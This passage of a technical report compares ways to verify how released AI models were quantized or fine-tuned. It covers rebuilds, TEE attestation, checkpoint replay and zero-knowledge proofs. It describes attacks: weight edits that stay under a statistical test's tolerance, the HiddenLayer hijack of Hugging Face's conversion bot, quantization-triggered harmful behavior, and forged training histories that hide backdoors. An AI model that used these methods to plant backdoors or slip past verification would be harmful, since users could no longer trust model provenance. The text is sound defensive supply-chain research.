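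A merge may also leave many tensors unchanged. Gan and Ghodsi propose signing a digest of each layer as well as of the whole model, which would let a verifier confirm that the unchanged layers still match the base.

### When the files nearly match

Liu and Tsai's results suggest that it is unsafe for a verifier to accept a rebuilt file that differs slightly from the published one. Changing only the compiler's use of fused arithmetic altered 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly by tiny amounts. In the same model, an attacker could scatter about 2 million small changes without exceeding the honest variation that Liu and Tsai's statistical test had to allow.

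Carefully chosen edits are more dangerous. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the stored values for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every edit was small enough to pass the test. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. A safer option is for the verifier to accept a short list of exact digests, one for each build environment the publisher might have used, but this requires knowing the possible environments.

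Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, a verifier has to recompute roughly 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. The verifier would normally also have to download all the original weights to check that they match the developer's signature, which removes much of the saving from sampling.

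### The cost of checking a 7-billion-parameter model

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. A typical 4-bit format stores a 16-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, so it uses (32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. A rebuilder who quantizes the model to this format therefore reads 14 GB and writes about 3.9 GB.

Downloading the original takes about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Reading and writing the files takes about 18 seconds on a drive that handles 1 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi's slowest figure for conventional hashing works out to about 0.25 GB per second, if their test model used 32 bits per weight. At that speed, hashing both files takes just over a minute. Quantization usually takes minutes on a desktop processor. The whole check should therefore take well under an hour, most of it downloading, and one rebuilder can do it for everyone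 who uses the file.

A consumer who accepts an attestation downloads only the 3.9 GB file, which they needed anyway, and can hash it in about 16 seconds. This helps someone whose phone has room for the quantized model but not the original, but they could also rely on published results from independent rebuilders without using more space.

### What publishers record

Missing information is a bigger obstacle than cost. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model files. None recorded everything that Liu and Tsai's procedure required. GGUF has no standard field for the compiler, the processor or the treatment of fused arithmetic, and no repository's description gave all three. Only 19 descriptions named the llama.cpp release.

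The count of zero reflects what publishers disclosed, not whether a rebuild can succeed. Liu and Tsai reproduced the main 4-bit file in three of the 198 repositories by guessing the environment correctly, and they did not try most of the others. But those three came from a publisher who discloses more than most. In the full sample, 111 repositories supplied a full-precision GGUF file and, if they had used one, the calibration file. The number rises to 148 if public weights for the declared base model also count, but for a fine-tuned model those may be the weights from before fine-tuning.

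### The hijacked conversion service

Hugging Face runs a free service that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. A user enters the name of a repository, and the service converts its weights. An official account, SFconvertbot, then submits the new file as a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept. Anyone could ask for any public repository to be converted.

In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take over the conversion service. The researchers hid code in a PyTorch file that ran when the service loaded it. The converter normally rejected output more than 1% larger than the input, but the hidden code replaced that check with a harmless function. On the live service, the researchers got their malicious model converted and made the machine contact an outside server.

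The token that let the service act as SFconvertbot was in the same container as the converter, so an attacker could have stolen it and proposed altered weights to any repository on the site under the official name. HiddenLayer did not take the token. Its researchers showed on a copy of the setup that injected code stayed active after a page reload, which suggests that one malicious model could have tampered with other people's later conversions.

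The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in a popular Google model it examined, but asked whether someone might already have exploited the flaw.

An older copy of the conversion script on Hugging Face loads PyTorch files without restrictions. The current script uses PyTorch's weights-only mode, which is meant to accept tensors and simple data but refuse arbitrary code. This closes the route HiddenLayer used. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an account of the fix, so it is unclear how long the service remained exposed. The script still loads the file and submits the pull request in one process, so a new flaw in the loader could put the token at risk again.

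A second conversion on a clean machine would have exposed altered weights, because repackaging should leave every number unchanged. Hugging Face's current script compares the weights before and after conversion, but malicious code that has taken over the process can disable that check, just as HiddenLayer disabled the size check. The rebuilder also needs a safe loader, because malware in the original file could otherwise take over both machines and make their outputs agree.

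Signed provenance would have helped against a thief who used the stolen token from another computer, provided owners refused files without a provenance record from the conversion service. But if the malware was running inside the service, as at TanStack, the record could have listed the correct converter and original weights along with the digest of a backdoored file. SLSA Level 3's rules on secrets and isolation would still have protected the signing key and other customers' conversions.

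Rebuilding can also check a past conversion that ran without an attestation, when it is too late to produce a trustworthy one. For example, anyone can still convert a PyTorch file from before 2024 and compare its tensors with those SFconvertbot proposed, as long as the repository has kept both.

### Choosing between a rebuild and an attestation

For an open model, repackaging and simple rounding take little enough compute and are exact enough that a consumer shouldn't need to trust a converter. The same is true of GGUF quantization if the publisher uses a recent release, turns off fused arithmetic, and releases the importance matrix and the format of each tensor. This conclusion rests mainly on Liu and Tsai's work, which covers a few models, one conversion program and mostly one publisher. But a publisher can check whether a particular file reproduces by converting it on two different machines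 before release.

Attestation is the better choice when a company won't release its original weights or calibration data. It is also the safer choice for GPTQ, AWQ and merges on GPUs until someone measures how well they reproduce. The attestation should include the digests of the original weights and the calibration file.

The quantized model needs its own safety tests, whichever method the consumer uses. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) demonstrated the first attack on GGUF formats in which harmful behavior appears only after the weights are quantized, even though no one tampers with the quantization.

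The publishers of many GGUF files already in circulation made no attestation at build time and recorded too little for a reliable rebuild. A publisher who still has the original weights can remedy this by converting them again with recorded settings and releasing the result under a new digest.

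## Fine-tuning when a rerun is costly or inexact

The case for accepting a signed record instead of repeating the build is strongest for fine-tuning. A second run can take hundreds of GPU-hours, it normally produces different weights, and the training data are often private. However, small jobs take little compute to repeat, and developers can make training exactly reproducible if they accept slower runs. There is also little evidence that attested fine-tuning works on large models.

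### Why two runs drift apart

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Computing the gradient involves floating-point sums with many terms, so two runs stay identical only if they add the same numbers in the same order.

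*DASH* (2026) describes how the order of additions changes in attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Each group of GPU threads normally adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order varies from run to run. Different kernels, the small programs that perform operations on the GPU, may also group the additions differently, and some software times several kernels and picks the fastest.

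The number of GPUs also affects the result, because each one computes part of a sum before the GPUs combine their results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies this as a major unsolved cause of varying output when several GPUs share a model's layers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) adds that ordinary data loaders change the order of the examples when the number of workers changes. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce different random numbers from the same seed.

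Small differences can then grow. Let w be one weight, η the learning rate and g(w) the gradient. An update gives

w′ = w − ηg(w)

If a second run starts from w + δ, the gap after the update is approximately

δ′ = (1 − ηh)δ

where h is the rate at which the gradient changes as w changes. A positive h (up to a point) shrinks the gap and a negative h widens it. If ηh = −0.01, the gap grows by 1% per update, and after 1,000 updates it is about 21,000 times as large. A real model has billions of interacting weights, so some differences die out while others grow.

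Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into weight changes, can enlarge a small difference between runs in a single step. It divides each change by the size of recent gradients, so a tiny gradient can move a weight as far as a large one. If the first gradient for a weight is 0.000001 in one run and −0.000001 in another, Adam moves that weight by almost the full learning rate in both runs, but in opposite directions.

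*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same seed and settings produced models whose prediction error differed by up to about 0.02 nats, or about a 2% change in the probability given to the correct next piece of text. In unstable settings, rounding differences could determine whether training stalled. These models had weights with only two possible values, so the figure may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Still, two honest runs can produce equally good models with different digests.

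### What exactness costs

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility across different kinds of hardware. A rebuilder may need only something close to determinism, because the publisher can include the model and number of GPUs in the specified environment and the rebuilder can rent the same ones.

Deterministic training is fairly practical on a single kind of hardware. According to *DASH*, adding numbers in a fixed order during attention reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, and better scheduling makes the slow part of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. Companies increasingly train this way as standard practice because exact repeats help engineers find out why a run failed.

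Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers, also requires exact text generation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes kernels that gave identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut that loss to about 34%. They also worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

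Getting identical results on different hardware takes much more work. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps bit for bit on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes this possible by adding numbers in a fixed order and turning off fused arithmetic. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero on every machine, because Apple's GPUs do. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work.

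The training text forms one fixed sequence of windows. With R workers, window m goes to worker r when

m mod R = r

Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes which machine processes a window, but not which windows belong to a step.

| Setup | Slowdown against optimized PyTorch |
|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 6.8 times |
| 8 GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 12.2 times |
| 48 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 5.2 times |
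| 48 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic, with a digest of the training state at every step | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues summarise the slowdown from RepOps as about fivefold. That figure excludes the time spent computing digests, which the released run did at every step. It is also lower because the network between the machines was slow, which hurt PyTorch more than RepOps. Many fine-tuning jobs fit on one machine, so the figures for eight GPUs are a better guide.

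Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic to reduce the slowdown, and the model ended up about 0.2 nats worse than a 16-bit version trained in PyTorch. The exact match also doesn't rule out a flaw in RepOps, which the paper calls proprietary, because every auditor uses the same library and the flaw would appear in all their results.

### The price of a rerun

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model forward and four to compute the gradients. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens therefore takes

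6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

In Gensyn's PyTorch test on one machine, each H100 performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed the job takes about 290 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on eight GPUs. Training a low-rank adapter instead cuts the GPU-hours by up to about a third, because it doesn't require gradients for the frozen base weights.

A consumer who accepts a signed record has to hash 140 GB of weights, which takes about nine minutes on an ordinary processor even at 0.25 GB per second, the slow rate for conventional hashing. Checking the signature should take a fraction of a second. Signing is also quick: Gan and Ghodsi measured about 9 milliseconds on a GPU. The rerun takes nearly 1,900 times as much machine time as hashing the weights and checking the signature, on far more expensive machines. If exact training across hardware is 6.8 times slower, the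 developer and every rebuilder each need about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Fine-tuning a small model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10 million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or under four minutes on one H100 at the same speed. A small job probably uses the GPU less efficiently, but even a run 12 times slower would take less than an hour. If the data are public, the cost of a rerun is a poor reason to prefer attestation for a job this small.

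### What an attested run records

If a company fine-tunes a model inside a TEE, the provenance should contain at least the following entries.

| Entry | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Base weights | The digest of the model that training started from |
| Dataset commitment | One digest that covers every training example |
| Code and environment | The version of the training script and the digests of its libraries and container image |
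| Configuration | The learning rate, batch size, number of steps and layers to train |
| Seed and sampling rule | The order of the examples and the other random choices |
| Hardware | The type and number of GPUs, and their driver version |
| Output | The digest of the adapter or the fine-tuned weights |

Tan and colleagues propose a similar list that also covers start and finish times and a digest of the training logs. Anyone who wants to repeat the run needs the seed and the hardware details, which are of little use to someone who simply accepts the record.

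If the dataset commitment is the root of a Merkle tree like Kettle's, the company can prove that it trained on a particular document without revealing the rest. Proving that it did not train on a document is harder, and with a simple tree the company would have to reveal the whole dataset. Imamura notes that a digest hides its input only if nobody can guess that input, and a short customer record might be guessable. Mixing a secret random value into each record before hashing keeps outsiders from checking their guesses against the digest.

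The trusted code has to compute the commitment from the data it trains on, because otherwise the machine's operator could supply different examples. Gan and Ghodsi hash each batch as it reaches the GPU. In a test with small batches, checking the data took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare images and 5% of the time needed for text. When a CPU did the hashing, the figures were 41% and 76%. Their method adds up the digests of the examples, so shuffling doesn't change the total, and the record has to specify the order separately.

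### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, February 2025), from Intel Labs, describes a prototype that uses Intel's TDX to produce such records for a whole pipeline. A program running beside the training job computes digests of all inputs and outputs and tracks changes to the weights and settings. At the end, it signs a record that includes the TEE's attestation. Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back through earlier steps. The prototype stores the records in a modified version of Rekor.

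The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker had versions built on two models of about 2 billion parameters each. With Atlas, training took less than 8% longer in every test, and for BERT most of the extra time went into producing the records. The paper calls these results preliminary and doesn't break them down by test.

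Spoczynski and colleagues also cite earlier work by Chrapek and others, who ran a fine-tuning system for Llama 2 in Intel's SGX and TDX with an overhead below 10%. Both results are for TEEs on CPUs. Atlas protects data on its way to a GPU but leaves attestation of the GPU to future hardware support, so its 8% figure is weak evidence of the overhead for a 70-billion-parameter job.

### Training inside GPU TEEs

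When several GPUs train a model together, they exchange gradients at every step. A TEE has to encrypt this traffic because the links between the GPUs are outside the protected chips. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the common arrangement in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model. With n GPUs and k exchanges per step, encryption and authentication take

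4k(n − 1) operations

Training the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL required 142 exchanges per step, or 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Training slowed by a factor of 41.6 for this model and by an average factor of 8.68 across the six models tested. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to a factor of about three.

Nvidia had not released drivers for this use, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it. On a single GPU, the imitation came within 16% of a real TEE's speed, but they could not make the same comparison on multiple GPUs. They also gave each GPU only one GPT-2 example at a time, which left little computation between data exchanges.

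Newer measurements on real hardware are much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained two models on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off.

| Model and arithmetic | Time per step without a TEE | Time per step with a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
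| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Encrypted traffic between the GPUs caused all of the increase, and the arithmetic ran at full speed. A 13% increase would add about 38 GPU-hours to the 290 GPU-hour job. That time is added only once, however many consumers rely on the record, while a single rerun would take another 290 GPU-hours.

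These figures come from one machine and from Confidential.ai, which develops Kettle and has an interest in low overheads. They exclude the time to start the virtual machine and produce an attestation. Fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model might just fit on such a machine. It needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, at a typical 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and Adam's running averages, and the eight GPUs have nearly 1.5. A larger job would need several machines, where the TEE blocks direct transfers between GPUs and the network. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting overhead.

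Using a TEE may also make the run harder to repeat elsewhere. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia disables precise GPU timing inside a TEE, so software that chooses kernels by speed can't rely on its measurements. A rebuilder without a TEE might therefore use different kernels and get different weights, unless both sides fix the choice of kernels in advance.

If nobody can repeat the run, the consumer has no other protection against attacks such as TEE.fail, so it would help if outsiders could verify at least part of the training.

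### Replaying part of a run

A trainer can divide a run into segments and save a checkpoint, the complete training state, at the end of each. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the one the trainer saved. The trainer must publish digests of all the checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could train only those segments honestly.

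Gensyn published a digest for each of Open-1B's 80,957 training steps and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. In the main part of the run, a step took about 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so repeating one on a single H100 should take about 22 minutes. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor presumably also has to recompute the steps since the earlier one. Recomputing all 100 steps would take about 37 hours. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and after each restart the team compared digests for the steps it repeated.

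Checking a random sample is cheap but weak. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter run has 1,000 segments and an attacker alters one of them. An auditor who replays 50 uses about 15 GPU-hours and misses the altered segment with probability

1 − 50/1,000 = 95%

If an attacker alters only one of a run's 1,000 segments, the auditor has to replay 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the attacker has to alter 60 segments, replaying 50 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and those could all be in one segment.

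Gensyn's solution is to share the work among many auditors. If 100 independent auditors each choose 50 segments at random, the chance that all of them miss the altered segment is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Each auditor should probably also replay the last few segments every time, since little training follows them that could undo a change made there.

Storage limits this method for large models. With Open-1B's number formats, a checkpoint takes 10 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 700 GB, and 1,000 of them would take 700 TB. Downloading one at 1 gigabit per second would take over an hour and a half, much longer than the 18 GPU-minutes needed to replay the segment. An adapter with 100 million parameters needs only about 1 GB per checkpoint, because the base weights never change and can be left out.

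In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer keeps its checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The verifier replays some of the training segments between checkpoints and accepts the run if each result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Because an exact match isn't required, training can run at full speed on ordinary software, but the tolerance has to be at least as large as the differences between honest runs.

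An attacker can use that tolerance many times. The verifier starts every replay from a published checkpoint, so it doesn't measure the error carried over from earlier segments. An attacker who pushes the weights in the same direction by the permitted amount in each of 1,000 segments could move them up to 1,000 times that amount, unless the training pulls them back. Random honest errors partly cancel, so they would typically add up to only about 32 times that amount.

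A forger who has a finished model, perhaps a stolen one, can also skip the training and try to invent a series of checkpoints that leads to that model, spaced closely enough for every replay to pass. Akgül, Borg and colleagues note in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) that later studies of proof-of-learning also considered trainers who keep incomplete logs or select favourable checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues conclude that such methods give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor. Exact replay leaves an attacker no tolerance to exploit, which is the main security argument for accepting its overhead.

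### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

Akgül and colleagues propose a proof that covers every training step, so the consumer doesn't need to sample steps. The trainer first commits to the dataset and the training program. For each step, it then proves that the batch was drawn from that dataset by the agreed rule and that the weight changes followed from that batch. It then combines these proofs into one. The method applies to low-rank adapters and can keep the choice of examples secret.

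The proof system uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers, so the order of additions doesn't matter. It also approximates some functions, which raises the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 2–3%. Proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for adapters of rank 8 and 16 with 2,048 tokens. The final proof was 4–6 MB and took less than 0.2 seconds to check.

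If each step covered a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, a job with 1 billion tokens would have about 490,000 steps. Proving them one after another would take three to six months, even if a 70-billion-parameter model were no slower than the one tested. A job with 10 million tokens would take one or two days. More machines might shorten these times, and larger batches would change the estimates.

Nobody appears to have confirmed these results independently. The paper is also uneven, with long passages on Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with fine-tuning. Its figures justify testing the approach further, but not yet relying on it.

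| Method | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the consumer or auditor | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested run (tested with 41–43 billion parameters) | 11–24% more time per step | Hashing the weights and checking a signature | A flaw in the TEE, or an attacker with physical access |
| Exact replay (Open-1B, 1.6 billion parameters) | Training 5 to 12 times slower, plus storage | About 22 minutes per step on one H100 | Nobody replays the altered segment |
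| Proof-of-learning | Storage for checkpoints | Replaying the chosen segments | Changes small enough to pass, or a forged history |
| Zero-knowledge proof (adapters of rank 8 and 16) | 17–31 seconds of proving per step | Less than 0.2 seconds | A bug in the proof software |

Outside auditors cannot use either replay method when the data is private. A company could let an auditor work inside its own systems, but the public would then have to trust that auditor. For a large model fine-tuned on private data, an attested run is therefore the only one of the four methods that has been measured at close to the right scale, and those measurements cover speed but not security.

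### Poisoned data and later audits

As with ordinary builds, none of these methods detects harmful inputs. If a public dataset contains a few documents that plant a backdoor, the four methods can confirm only that the trainer used that dataset as declared. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues note that an audit can expose undeclared data but doesn't remove biases from the declared data.

Supporters of attestation can reply that a faithful record makes a later audit possible. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its records for every model trained on it, just as it can search for a flawed library. The company also can't pass off a cleaned-up copy of the dataset to investigators, because the copy's digest would not match the recorded one.

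The data can stay private during the audit. In Imamura's scheme, an auditor could scan a training set inside a TEE and issue a certificate with the same digest as the training record, although Imamura has so far tried the scheme only on a Python script.

A later audit is possible only if the company keeps the data, because nobody can recover a dataset from its digest. A company that deletes customer records after training, perhaps because it promised to, can still prove that it used a particular dataset but can't let anyone examine it. It should run the audit before it deletes the records. Even then, a scan for known problems may miss a handful of documents among millions, especially if each one looks harmless by itself.
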